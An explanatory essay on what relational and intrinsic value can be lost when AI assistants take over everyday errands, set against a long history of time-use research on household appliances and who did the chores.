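# AI Assistants and the Relational Value of Everyday Tasks

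## What can be lost when a chore is done for you?

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, such as drafting a letter or booking a table. Handing a task to an assistant, a machine or another person is called delegation. A task's output is the result people ordinarily do it for, such as clean clothes or a booked appointment. Many everyday tasks are also valuable in other ways, and this value can be lost even when an assistant gets the output right. Some tasks have relational value, because doing them brings people together, expresses care or keeps a relationship going. Some have intrinsic value, meaning worth to the person who does them, whatever the output.

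A grandson might ring his grandmother every few weeks to ask which of the medicines she relies on are running low, then ring the pharmacy, and ring her back to say when she can collect. Most of what they say to each other on these calls has nothing to do with her medicines. One day he tells his AI assistant to phone the pharmacy and text her the result. The pharmacist confirms the refill, and the assistant sends her the correct details. She gets her tablets and he doesn't have to wait on hold, but the two of them haven't spoken.

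The loss in this case may be small or absent, since he may ring her on Sundays anyway, or she may have found the calls a nuisance and prefer a text. The case shows only that a task can be done perfectly and still leave two people with less than they had before. Looking at each part of the errand helps to identify what they might lose.

### Four things in one errand

When a grandson handles his grandmother's prescription refill, the output is the refill itself. He probably gets little from doing the job, although some people like being the one who sorts things out. The errand also creates contact as a by-product, because he has to talk to her to run it. It also has a meaning that depends on who does it. A grandmother might tell a neighbour with some pride, "My grandson sees to my prescriptions," and a punctual text from a piece of software doesn't give her the same thing to say. Contact and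 meaning are both kinds of relational value, but they work differently enough that it helps to treat them separately.

Other tasks mainly supply one of the four. Scrubbing a bath is nearly all output. Most people want a clean bath, don't care who cleaned it, and would happily never scrub one again. Baking can be almost the opposite. Someone who spends a Saturday on a sourdough loaf knows they could have bought a better one in five minutes, but they wanted to spend the day kneading and waiting. If a machine made the loaf overnight, they would lose the activity they wanted, even though they still got the bread.

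When you ask a colleague a question, the answer may be trivial and asking is not particularly enjoyable, but she finds out what you are working on, you find out that she is leaving in March, and the next question comes easier. A condolence note needn't involve any contact, since the writer posts it and expects no reply. Writing it is usually unpleasant and the prose is often clumsy, but it matters that this friend wrote it, and a more graceful note by a stranger would be worth less to the widow who opens it.

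Lost contact is easier to replace than lost meaning. If the grandson finds another reason to ring his grandmother, or rings for no reason, they recover most of what the errand gave them. The condolence note has no such substitute, because its worth was tied to that person writing it. It is also unclear whether the widow loses anything if she never learns that a machine wrote the note. People who locate the value in her experience will say no, and people who locate it in what her friend did will say yes. This question doesn't arise for the phone call, because the grandmother knows whether the phone rang. How others judge a person who hands over such writing is a separate question, which *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) investigated in six studies with 3,935 British participants.

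The losses also fall on different people. When the baker delegates the baking, the baker bears the loss and is well placed to notice it. When the grandson delegates the call, much of the loss falls on his grandmother, who gave no instruction and may not know that he gave one. Recent research on delegation has mostly looked at the first kind of loss. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI might do for them, and proposed the term "experiential value" for what "users derive from participating in the process of performing an activity". This is a useful idea, equivalent to intrinsic value, but it covers only value to users, and the grandmother isn't a user. They also asked how far each task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about, which is closer to her situation, though a refill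 can serve her well-being whether or not anyone calls.

### Reid's paid-worker test

Since 1934, economists have had a rule for deciding which household activities count as work, and it also separates output from the other three goods fairly cleanly. The economist Margaret Reid set it out in the opening chapter of *Economics of Household Production*, translated into Spanish as *¿Qué es la producción doméstica?* (2016).

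Reid wanted her profession to notice unpaid work. The United States had 27.5 million families of two or more people in 1930, and in the great majority of them this work filled a good part of the day. To study it, she needed to distinguish work from everything else people do at home, and the existing definitions of production didn't let her do that. Defining it as altering material things would exclude the work of teachers and shopkeepers. Several textbooks of the time defined it as creating satisfaction, which would include saying good morning, swimming in the lake, and gathering at the table as a family.

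Reid's solution was to ask whether you could pay someone else to do the activity. Ironmonger's *Household Production and the Household Economy* quotes her original wording, which says that an activity that "might be delegated to a paid worker" "shall be deemed productive". Economists now call this the third-person criterion. Reid's full definition of home production covers the unpaid activities that household members carry on by and for themselves, and that bought goods or paid services could replace if the family's income, market conditions and personal tastes allowed. Cooking dinner is therefore production, while eating it is consumption because nobody can eat it for you. An activity can be productive even if its result does no one any good. When a friend insisted that icing a cake was unproductive because it was unnecessary and sometimes bad for the family, Reid replied that it counted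 if it satisfied a desire.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) still uses this criterion, asking whether someone would pay a person from outside the home to do the activity. It includes child care, which parents pay for, and excludes watching television, which nobody pays a stranger to do for them.

Output fits this test almost by construction, since output is what a paid worker can supply. The other three goods fare as follows.

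Reid classed an activity as consumption when its only benefit lies in doing it, as with swimming for pleasure or playing the piano for self-expression. She added that playing the piano becomes partly productive if the person simply wants to hear music and doesn't mind where it comes from. The classification therefore depends on what the player wants. The Saturday baker's work is likewise productive because it yields bread, but the pleasure of baking is consumption.

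Meaning that depends on who did the task also falls outside production. Reid called an activity personal if a particular person has to perform it because of their relationship with whoever benefits, not because of any skill. Writing a condolence note seems to qualify, though that depends on whether the activity is supplying the words or offering condolence. A paid worker can supply the words, which have long been sold in printed cards, but only the friend can offer the condolence.

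Contact that comes as a by-product of a chore is hard to classify, and Reid saw the difficulty in 1934. She described a mother who could pay someone to do certain chores but keeps them for herself because she believes that doing them builds her bond with her child. Reid counted these chores as production because a hired worker could do them, whatever the mother's reason for keeping them. She left out the bond itself, which no one can delegate. The grandson's errand is the same kind of case, because Reid's test would count the errand and leave out the relationship that comes with it.

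The same thing happens one step later, when statisticians put a price on the hours. In the National Research Council's *Home Production* (2005), a panel advising on American national accounts recommended valuing an hour of housework at what a replacement would cost, ideally adjusted for skill. The formula is simple:

*value of an hour = b × the specialist's hourly wage*

Here *b* stands for how productive the householder is compared with the specialist. It is close to one for making toast and may be close to zero for plumbing. Now suppose the grandson records his afternoon in a time diary, a record of what a person did through the day. If he enters the long, wandering call to his grandmother as part of the errand, the errand looks slower and *b* falls. If he enters it as socialising, it doesn't count as home production at all. No entry he could make would add the conversation to the recorded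 value of the errand. Even productive by-products can go unrecorded. The panel noted that half an hour of watching television while minding a young child can be recorded as leisure, which leaves out the child care.

The accountants made no mistake here, since the panel said plainly that it wanted to measure the production of output, not welfare. It acknowledged that someone who repairs her own roof may enjoy the creative side of the job, but answered that people enjoy paid jobs too, and that this is no reason to leave their wages out of national income. It also warned that, beyond some point, hired carers may be a "highly imperfect substitute" for a parent's time. Reid was more explicit, writing that her dividing line had no ethical implication and that family relationships matter a great deal to human satisfaction and well-being.

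Critics have found other faults with Reid's criterion. In *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, Wood (1997) argued that it implicitly applies a market standard, recognizing unpaid work only as far as it resembles something people buy, which helps keep the rest marginal. Ironmonger pointed out that it makes a student's own studying unproductive, since you would not learn the piano by paying someone to take the lessons for you. Both objections also bear on delegation. Saying that someone else could do a task is a statement about its output, and Reid never said that nothing would be lost if someone else did it.

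### When the paid worker costs almost nothing

For most families the paid worker in Reid's test was hypothetical. She looked to rich households to find out which tasks people could delegate, because they were the ones who could afford to. Very few people have ever hired someone to ring a pharmacy. Her definition has an "if" in it, about income and market conditions, and for small errands that "if" has kept most delegable tasks undelegated. (Ironmonger proposed widening the test to cover whatever a household could get by renting equipment as well as by hiring labour, which is a fair description of a software subscription.)

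That condition is starting to disappear because of agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal the user sets. In September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you*, Pixel 11 owners could test a feature that lets Google's assistant call businesses for them. By 17 November, Newsroom America reported, Google was rolling out a "Task mode" in which the assistant calls businesses, analyses utility bills and completes purchases within spending caps. The Singapore-based company AI Rudder announced a similar calling service for several other assistants in a press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (2026). The company said that Meta's personal agent, Muse, had more than five million US downloads in three weeks, and that users were already trying to hand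 over calls they used to make themselves, such as moving a dinner booking or chasing the dry cleaner. AI Rudder has a commercial interest in saying this, but the examples are ordinary enough to be believable.

Health care is moving the same way, for both patients and clinics. Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, expects patients' own agents to start making appointments. He told Bruce (2026), in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, that health systems must either block these agents or build their own. Amazon has begun selling clinics an agent that handles incoming patient calls unaided. In *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, Kayser (2026) quotes an Amazon director as saying that health systems report up to 60 percent of patient calls are about routine things like bookings and refills. With agents on both sides, the grandson's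 agent could ask a clinic's agent about the tablets with no person on the call.

The harm here is indirect: the grandson has lost his reason to ring his grandmother. The better-known worry about chatbots as companions is that he would talk to a machine in her place.

Should designers build assistants to recognise when a chore has relational or intrinsic value, and to act differently when it does? The obvious argument against this is that the grandson is an adult who knows his grandmother, while the assistant has only a line of text to go on. He asked for a refill, and comments on his family life would be uninvited. Chores have also worn many people out, and their charm is easiest to see for those who haven't had to do them. AI Rudder's service already asks the user to approve each call, and one could argue that a person who has read and approved the plan has had every chance to reconsider.

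Whether the assistant should mention the lost conversation depends largely on what he was thinking about when he pressed it. If he considered that loss and decided he could accept it, or that he would ring her properly at the weekend, the assistant should make the call without raising the matter. But people easily overlook contact that comes as a by-product of a chore, and he may never have thought of the pharmacy run as what kept the two of them talking. In that case his instruction is good evidence that he wants the refill and the time, but very little evidence that he is willing to lose the conversation.

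## Did household appliances save time?

The grandson who delegates the pharmacy call wants to save time, and families have used machines for chores for the same reason for about a century. Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether the machines did save time. The sociologist Allison Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, concedes that the question may seem inane, since nobody now boils water and gets out a washboard on laundry day. Researchers disagree partly because a machine can shorten each load of washing without reducing a housewife's weekly housework, and her housework can decrease while her husband's increases.

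### Two generations of diaries

The dispute began in 1974 with a report by the sociologist Joann Vanek. She found that American housewives in the mid-1960s spent about as long on housework as housewives in the 1920s had, although nearly every known domestic appliance had spread through American homes in between. Her early figures came from time diaries that home economists collected with federal money under the Purnell Act of 1925. Thousands of housewives, many of them on farms, wrote down what they did around the clock for seven days. Vanek compared the published results of twelve of these studies with a national diary survey from 1965.

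Diaries are much better evidence here than people's estimates of how long they usually spend on things. The economist Valerie Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, cites surveys in which the hours people remembered spending on their activities added up to between 187 and 250 a week, more than the 168 hours in a week.

The sociologists Jonathan Gershuny and John Robinson challenged Vanek with newer diaries. Their 1988 paper, *Historical changes in the household division of labor*, used American surveys from 1965, 1975 and 1985 and three British surveys from roughly the same years. Because families had shrunk over that period and more women had taken paid jobs, they compared women in equivalent circumstances, and found that women in the 1980s still did substantially less housework than women in the 1960s. Robinson's American averages, printed in the Los Angeles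 Times (1988), fell from 27 hours a week for women in 1965 to 19.5 in 1985, while men's rose from 4.6 to 9.8.

These findings contradict Vanek less than they seem to, because her comparison ends at about the time theirs begins. Vanek also counted everything a full-time housewife did for her household, including child care and shopping, whereas Gershuny and Robinson's finding concerned routine housework, and Robinson's 27 hours is an average for all women, including those with jobs. *Is Anyone Doing the Housework?* (Bianchi, Milkie and colleagues, 2000), which left out child care and shopping, found that American housework hours had fallen steadily since 1965, mainly because women were doing less.

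Ramey's breakdown of housewives' weeks shows how much depends on the choice of definition:

| Hours per week | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and clearing up | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Washing, ironing and mending clothes | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Looking after children and other people | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
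| Shopping, household management, travel, other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

The totals barely differ. But if you add up only food, cleaning and clothes, the town housewife of the 1920s spent nearly 41 hours on them and the housewife of 1965 spent 33. (Vacuum cleaners seem to have made no difference at all to the hours people spent cleaning the house, which may surprise anyone who has beaten a rug.)

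Gershuny later returned to Vanek's evidence in *Housework now takes much less time* (Gershuny and Harms, 2016), which used many of the original diaries, found in the US National Archives. The diaries included names and addresses, so the researchers could find more than 93 percent of the women in the census and learn about their households. They found that the pattern in the table continued over 85 years, with less time spent on cooking and cleaning partly offset by more on child care and shopping. By their calculation, most of the change came from women in similar circumstances behaving differently, rather than from changes in circumstances such as family size and paid work. They present this as a refutation of Vanek and attribute some of the change in behaviour to labour-saving technology. That attribution is an inference, since "behaviour" here covers whatever the measured circumstances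 leave unexplained, which could include buying ready-made clothes or caring less about ironing.

### How Ramey corrected the samples

Several economists dismissed Vanek's result because the women who kept diaries in the 1920s were not representative of American housewives. They suspected, for instance, that the busiest women had no time to fill in a diary. (Ramey replies that busy people are the most likely to answer time-use surveys.) Many economists relied instead on Stanley Lebergott's estimate that housewives' work fell by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966.

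Ramey went back to Lebergott's sources. One was a 1917 dissertation on 60 Pennsylvania families, which has two tables on neighbouring pages. The first shows the housewife's weekly hours of work, 56, and the second shows the total for everyone in the household, including hired help, which was 102. Lebergott had used the household total by mistake. His other source was a hypothetical example by the social reformer Charlotte Perkins Gilman.

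To replace these numbers, Ramey needed to work out what the diary-keepers' hours implied for the whole country. She used a study of Oregon housewives by Maud Wilson from the 1920s. The individual records no longer exist, but Wilson left hundreds of tables of averages for groups of women, sorted by features such as where they lived and how old their children were. Ramey ran a regression on those averages, a calculation that estimates how much each characteristic adds to a woman's hours. Rounded, her result was:

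*weekly hours = 44.1 + 1.9 × (number of children) + 16.9 (if the youngest is under one) + 6.9 (if the youngest is between one and five) + 6.1 (if she never went to high school)*

Ramey then put national census figures into this formula. In 1900 the average married housewife had 1.94 children at home. Thirteen percent had a baby under one, 31 percent had a youngest child between one and five, and about 95 percent had not gone beyond elementary school. That gives 44.1 + 3.6 + 2.2 + 2.1 + 5.8, or roughly 58 hours a week. The figures for 1960, when families were smaller and women had more schooling, give 52.5 hours.

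This method assumes that a woman with a given family and education worked the same hours in 1900 or 1960 as she did in the 1920s, so the formula cannot detect any effect of appliances. A check against outside data makes the method persuasive. The national diary survey of 1965 found that married housewives worked 51.8 hours, very close to the prediction from 1920s behaviour. In the reverse test, a formula Ramey fitted to the 1965 diaries predicted 51.8 hours for Wilson's women, who had recorded 52.7.

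She then estimated hours for everyone else. Home production by women aged 18 to 64 fell from about 47 hours a week in 1900 to 41 in 1965, and by another 12 hours by 2005. Men's rose from 4 hours to 17 over the century. The average for the entire population, including children and the elderly, rose slightly, from 16.4 hours to 18.5. Much of that rise occurred because children, who have never done much housework, fell from 40 percent of Americans in 1900 to 25 percent in 2005.

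The estimates for housewives rest on thousands of diaries, but those for other groups rest on less data. For married women with jobs in the 1930s, Ramey relied on 69 women in Rhode Island. Still, when she raised her 1900 figures for all the groups with uncertain estimates together, the average for working-age adults rose by only 2.6 hours, far too little to produce a decline close to Lebergott's.

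Electricity, running water and the main appliances spread mostly before 1950, but half of the twentieth-century fall in women's hours of household work came between 1965 and 1975. That timing makes it harder to credit the washing machine. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester did more to reduce those hours than washing machines and vacuum cleaners had. She also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as possible causes, and leaves the question open.

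### Owners and non-owners

The studies so far compared decades, using the passage of time as a proxy for the spread of appliances, without knowing which of the women keeping diaries owned a washing machine. *Appliances and their impact* (Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, 2004) compared owners directly with non-owners, using Australia's 1997 Time Use Survey, which asked people to keep diaries and list their household's appliances. It concluded that domestic technology rarely reduces women's unpaid work and sometimes increases it.

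Gershuny replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004). He accused them of treating differences between people as changes over time. He also objected to their calling the Australian survey a unique opportunity. Many diary surveys since 1980 have recorded household equipment, he argued, but researchers have seldom used the information because it is so hard to interpret.

To see how the error works, suppose the Hartes and the Nolans are neighbours with the same income and two children each. The Hartes cook every night, often for friends, and spend 14 hours a week in the kitchen. The Nolans live mostly on takeaways and spend six. The Hartes are sick of washing up, so they buy a dishwasher, and their 14 hours fall to 11. The Nolans don't buy one.

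| | Hours in the kitchen before | Hours in the kitchen now | Owns a dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartes | 14 | 11 | Yes |
| Nolans | 6 | 6 | No |

A survey taken now would show 11 hours of work in the home with a dishwasher and six in the home without one. The dishwasher would appear to add five hours of work, although it saved the family that bought it three. Adjusting for income and number of children wouldn't help, because the two families are identical in both. They differ in how much they like to cook, which the survey didn't measure. Statisticians call this unmeasured heterogeneity, and Gershuny complained that Bittman, Rice and Wajcman had named the problem but failed to avoid it.

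I could just as easily run the other way.

The error would make appliances seem to save more time than they do if, say, families who could afford a dishwasher also paid a cleaner. So Gershuny's objection shows that the Australian comparison can't tell us whether appliances save time, not that they do. It also weakens one piece of evidence on Vanek's side, which also comes from comparing different households. Several of the researchers who ran the 1920s studies noticed that women with electricity and plumbing did as much housework as women without, and Ramey found the same in Wilson's tables.

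### Where did the saved time go?

If a machine shortens a task but weekly hours of housework stay the same, other work must have filled the time, and higher standards may have created it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued in 2000 that appliances arrived just as the public was learning about germs and nutrition, so families wanted cleaner homes and better meals when these became easier to produce. If a machine halves the work of a load of washing but the family starts changing its shirts twice as often, the family has cleaner shirts but spends as much time on laundry as before.

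Economic theory allows for this. In Ramey's model, a household makes meals and clean clothes by combining machines with its own time. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, written ε, which measures how readily machines can replace a person's hours. When appliances get cheaper:

- if ε is above 1, hours of housework fall relative to hours of paid work;
- if ε equals 1, the balance stays where it was;
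- if ε is below 1, hours of housework rise relative to hours of paid work.

A vacuum cleaner makes an hour of cleaning more productive, but someone still has to push it, and that person may reasonably decide to clean more. Ramey estimated ε at about 0.8 for twentieth-century America, though she calls the regression behind the estimate merely suggestive.

New tasks also took up some of the time. Housewives in 1965 spent about ten hours a week on shopping, travel and managing the household, compared with three or four in the 1920s. Buying bread and clothes saves the work of making them, but somebody has to drive to the shop and pay the bills. This was not obviously a good trade for the women. More than half of the farm wives in one 1920s study said cooking was the chore they enjoyed most, and Ramey notes that women have tended to rank household management about level with laundry. So some of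 the time that appliances and ready-made goods saved came from work many women liked.

Housewives also took over work that other people had been paid to do. Many families in 1900 hired a laundress or sent their washing out. Ramey estimates that servants worked eight hours a week per household in 1900, averaged over all households, and one hour by 1950. Immigration restrictions had made servants scarce, and *Less Work For Mother?*, by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan in Invention & Technology, describes the housewife doing with a vacuum cleaner what the maid had done with a broom. "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid," two wives told researchers in the 1920s. Housewives' diaries don't record this saving, because the hours saved were the maid's.

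The diaries do show that some of the time went to other people. Care of family members took 8.5 hours of a housewife's week in 1965, up from 7.2 in the towns and 3.9 on the farms of the 1920s. Ramey left playing with children out of her totals, to match the early studies, but it would have added half an hour a week for housewives in 1965 and 2.2 hours in 2005. Some of the time also went to television. Bowden and Offer (1994), in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, found that appliances did not shorten domestic working hours in the United States and Britain until television had taken up a large part of people's time at home. On that account, people cut back on housework when they had something else they wanted to do in the evening, and appliances made this easier.

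It is harder to show that appliances led women to take paid jobs. Some economists have called them "engines of liberation" for this reason, but Ramey's figures don't fit that explanation for the years before 1965, when an increase in men's housework offset the fall in women's hours.

### Stoves and taps in poorer countries

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries and often concerns the effect of a better machine in a home that already has running water and a cooker. The savings may be larger where families are getting these things for the first time. A review by Chandrasekaran, Cook and Jeuland (2022) found an average saving of nearly 76 minutes per household per day from improved water supplies, although estimates from individual studies ranged from less than a minute to three and a half hours.

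*Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt* (Assaad and Ragab, 2026) examines 12,979 married women from a 2023 survey. They spent nearly five hours a day on cooking, cleaning, shopping and similar chores. Women with a stove spent about 38 minutes less than women without one, after adjusting for education, income, family make-up and neighbourhood. The gap was similar whether or not the women had paid work. Results for other appliances were mixed. Having an automatic washing machine was associated with 26 fewer minutes of chores among women who worked outside the home, but there was no clear difference across the whole sample. Women with microwaves spent 15 minutes more on chores.

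Assaad and Ragab say they can't treat these figures as causal, and the Hartes and the Nolans are a good reason to believe them. The stove result is the most consistent, but about 95 percent of Egyptian households own a stove, so the comparison depends on the unusual few that don't. Assaad and Ragab distrust their electricity results because homes without electricity are so unlike the rest, and a milder version of that worry applies to stoves. Also, more than half of the 38 minutes came from cleaning and only seven minutes from cooking, where you would expect a stove to save the most time. A stove may well save an Egyptian woman a good deal of work, but 38 minutes is an unreliable estimate of how much.

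Studies of women's employment have similar problems. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025), in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, show that more people in Peru entered the labour force as imported appliances got cheaper, but many other things also changed in Peru between 1981 and 2017. Earlier researchers tried to get round the problem of household choice by using appliance ownership among single women in the same state to predict ownership among married women, and concluded that appliances raised married women's employment. Munro (2025) applied the same method to Brazilian data and got a similar result for washing machines. She also got a similar result for televisions, which don't reduce housework, so the apparent effect of washing machines may reflect other factors.

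A price change that families didn't choose gives better evidence. A rebate programme in China made appliances cheaper for rural households. Tewari and Wang (2021) found that the programme raised appliance ownership, cut housework and brought more women into paid work. Women accounted for most of the change in how households used their time.

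## Did appliances change who did chores together?

Averages of housewives' hours don't show who else did the chores. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that the new devices mainly replaced the work of men, children and servants, according to the University of Pennsylvania's summary. One woman then did alone what several people had shared. On this account, a machine can save a household a great deal of labour without saving the wife any, and she loses both the help and the company of the people who used to work with her.

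### The stove and the woodpile

Cooking over an open hearth took a lot of wood. Men cut and hauled it, children helped to carry it, and women cooked with it. In the middle of the nineteenth century, many families replaced the hearth with a cast-iron stove. Cowan wrote that stoves certainly saved work, "but the labor they saved was male", because the big change was in gathering fuel. In her view, the cooking itself barely changed, so a family with a new stove needed less of the husband's time but about as much of the wife's. Gorham quotes this passage in *Three Books on the History of Housework* and contrasts it with another historian's view that the stove was a great relief to women.

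Cowan saw the same pattern in almost every household chore. Men and children didn't take up other housework instead, because by then men were leaving home each day for paid work and children for school.

Her claim about male labour fits the next change of stove less well. Most middle-class kitchens switched from coal and wood to gas, oil or electricity by about 1930. In *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, Cowan (1976) listed the jobs that disappeared, such as loading fuel, clearing ashes and wiping up coal dust. A writer in the *Ladies' Home Journal* reckoned that getting rid of the coal stove halved the work of cleaning a kitchen. Much of the work saved by this change must have been women's.

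### How the washing came home

Many American women who did all their own cooking, sewing and cleaning still paid someone else to do the laundry. Laundresses were the most numerous of all specialised house servants, according to a passage from Cowan's book quoted in Rodale's *The hidden herstory of laundry*. Some came to the house and others took the washing home. Families could also send it to a commercial steam laundry, and by the 1920s almost every urban neighbourhood had one. Even some very poor families paid for laundry when the wife was disabled or worked full-time, according to Cowan's essay in Invention & Technology.

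The electric washer came next. Someone had to start and stop the early models, add the soap and feed wet clothes through a wringer, but the machines removed the worst of the scrubbing. Paying once for a washer also looked better than paying a laundry bill every week, in a comparison that counted the housewife's time as free. Some sellers also used openly racist arguments to turn white Southern families against Black laundresses. By 1941, 52 percent of American households owned a washer or could use one in their building.

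Families then had more to wash. Men gave up detachable collars, so the whole shirt had to be washed. No-iron fabrics arrived in the early 1960s, and families began washing shirts and skirts at home that they used to send to the cleaner. Cowan estimated that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had.

The number of servants per household had been falling for some time. Cowan's figures give 1.85 million household servants for 20.3 million households in 1910, or about one for every 11. By 1920 there was one for every 17. The history blog Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2013) gives lower ratios, one for every 15 households in 1900 and one for every 42 in 1950. By either count, most families never had a live-in maid, although a laundress could serve several families. For most families, Cowan's case therefore depends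 largely on unpaid helpers. Her 1976 paper includes unmarried daughters, maiden aunts and grandparents among the people who stopped sharing the housework, some because they had found jobs downtown. The loss of their help is harder to measure because nobody was counting unpaid helpers.

It is also unclear how much of this the machines caused. The number of servants fell sharply between 1910 and 1920, before manufacturers were mass-producing electric washers. Cowan thought cause and effect probably ran both ways, with the shortage of servants making families want machines and the machines making it easier to manage without servants.

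### Why didn't families share the work?

Families can share a washing machine or a kitchen. In 1868 and 1869 Melusina Fay Peirce proposed in the *Atlantic Monthly* that women take housework out of the home, run it as a cooperative business and charge their husbands for it. Cooperative dining clubs did well for a time in the late nineteenth century. In England, developers built 15 cooperative housekeeping schemes between 1874 and 1925, and the last of their communal services lasted until 1976.

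Cowan thought these schemes failed because most Americans preferred to live in their own homes with their own relatives, and believed that family life would lose something critical if strangers cooked all the food. The historian Dolores Hayden blamed business and government for promoting the single-family house, and feminists and socialists for never combining their causes. Gorham leans towards Hayden and calls Cowan's idea of choice simplistic, because it describes prosperous white families better than poor or Black ones. But she agrees with Cowan that Hayden exaggerated the importance of some of the experiments. Some of the sharing was also less equal than it sounds. When a dining club employed Black cooks and waitresses, its white organisers passed their kitchen work to other women.

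Cowan's explanation seems more convincing for kitchens than for laundries. Families had paid strangers to wash their sheets for decades, and many stopped when a machine became cheaper, so they seem to have been responding more to price than to a wish to protect family life. With meals, people do seem to have been protecting family life. They wanted to eat together at home, and they accepted that one person would do the cooking.

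### Borgmann's stove

The philosopher Albert Borgmann thought the shared work mattered as well. In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, a chapter of his book *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*, Borgmann (1984) described a pattern he called the device paradigm. A device supplies a commodity, which is what the device is for, and requires almost no skill, strength or attention from the people who use it. The commodity of central heating is warmth. He called a commodity "available" when people can have it instantly, everywhere, safely and easily. The machinery that produces the commodity tends to shrink or disappear from view, and engineers can change it completely and nobody minds as long as the house stays warm.

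Borgmann contrasted devices with "things", which are inseparable from the activities and relationships around them. His main example was a wood-burning stove. The mother lit it, the father supplied the logs, and the children kept it stocked. The stove gave the family warmth, a place to gather, skills to learn and a daily job each. When a furnace replaces it, they keep only the warmth. Borgmann's "commodity", here the warmth, corresponds to the output in the example of the grandson's errand, and he objected that devices supply the output alone.

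Borgmann and Cowan agree on who carried the wood. But the stove that Borgmann admired was itself a labour-saving device, and on Cowan's account it had already cut the father's share of the work. Borgmann's example also leaves out cooking, which somebody still has to do after a furnace removes the need to cut wood and fill the firebox. Cowan's evidence suggests that it will be the mother. Borgmann's paradigm describes what a household loses when it buys a device, but is much less informative about who goes on working.

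The family had not chosen these jobs either. Borgmann wrote that the stove "assigned" them, and granted that people often found them burdensome. Several critics press this point, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*. They argue that people tended a hearth because they needed the heat, and that it was often drudgery, so a modern campfire is a poor guide to what it was like. One of these critics, Peter-Paul Verbeek, argued that Borgmann had failed to distinguish two kinds of engagement, the effort a task takes and the meaning people find in it. In his view, technology usually reduces the effort but threatens the meaning only indirectly, and may even add to it. A CD player, for instance, lets more people listen to music.

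Borgmann distinguished good burdens, such as preparing a meal with friends, from bad ones, such as dying of cholera. Cowan's essay in Invention & Technology describes how illness also burdened whoever did the nursing. In 1885 a mother in Oklahoma wrote to her daughter about treating cholera with mustard plasters and hot bricks at the feet. Measles could keep a child in bed for a month, with a parent at the bedside. Few household tasks expressed more devotion than nursing a sick child, but hardly anyone would give up vaccines to bring it back.

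Cutting firewood falls somewhere in between. A father might have enjoyed it, while his ten-year-old hated filling the firebox on a January morning. But the critics' objection counts only against the idea that families valued the work. The grandson didn't take on the pharmacy run for the conversation either, and people can grow close over work they never chose.

### Were the families any closer?

Historians have documented who did the chores far better than how those people got along. For her 1976 paper, Cowan used magazine articles and advertisements, counts of servants, and studies of housewives' time. The magazine illustrations show a maid doing the laundry before the First World War and the housewife doing it by the end of the 1920s. They can't show whether a girl liked drying dishes with her aunt or whether the maid liked the people in the house.

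Borgmann's most detailed evidence about working relationships is weak for a different reason, which is that it comes from an employer. George Sturt, who ran a wheelwright's shop in England, recalled "kindly feeling" between employer and employed in his memoir. Some of the relationships that machines replaced were probably a strain on both sides. In 1918 General Electric advertised its vacuum cleaner as better than a maid because it wouldn't quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages.

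Divorce figures offer some indirect evidence. Sociologists had predicted that families would break up as machines took over the work that held them together. Divorce rose between the wars, but Cowan found that it rose more slowly in the middle and upper classes, who presumably had easier access to the new appliances. This counts against the simplest version of the prediction, though richer couples differed from poorer ones in many other ways, and couples can stay married even if they talk little.

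New chores also brought people together. While writing her essay, Cowan stopped five times to run errands by car. Three of those trips were to take a child to hockey practice, bring the child home, and pick up her husband from the station. These drives were housework, but they also gave her time with her family. It is hard to say whether mothers and daughters spent less time together in 1980 than in 1880, and harder still to say whether they enjoyed it less.

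Women's magazines gave chores more emotional meaning. Before the First World War, they treated housework without a servant as a trial to endure until a suitable one could be found. By the 1920s, they presented laundry as an expression of love and cooking as a way to encourage family loyalty, which made these jobs seem too important to leave to a servant. Cowan noticed that this suited advertisers, who could sell more soap and appliances to a woman who felt guilty and had no maid. She later allowed that the guilt in the advertisements might reflect new selling techniques more than any change in how women felt. This history is a reason for caution about any product, including an AI assistant, that presents chores as a way of showing care, even though the love may have been real.

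### Paid work

A woman with fewer hours of washing to do might take a job, which would bring her a wage, some independence and probably colleagues. The economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu made the best-known case for this in *Engines of Liberation* (2005), using a model in which cheaper appliances free married women for paid work.

Cowan doubted in 1976 that appliances had helped married women into paid work, at least between the wars. The wives who took jobs then mostly went into factories and were the least likely to have labour-saving devices at home, while middle-class wives, who had the devices, stayed at home. This is a weak test, though, because a husband's good salary could both pay for a washing machine and make a second wage unnecessary. Appliances might have helped women at every income level into work without the effect showing up in a comparison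 between rich and poor.

By 1983 she had refined her view, arguing that most wives took jobs because they needed the money and that appliances were "catalysts" that made this possible. With a washing machine, a dishwasher and the occasional frozen dinner, a woman could work full-time without her family living any worse. Modern medicine helped too, since a mother with a job no longer had to fear that a child would need months of nursing.

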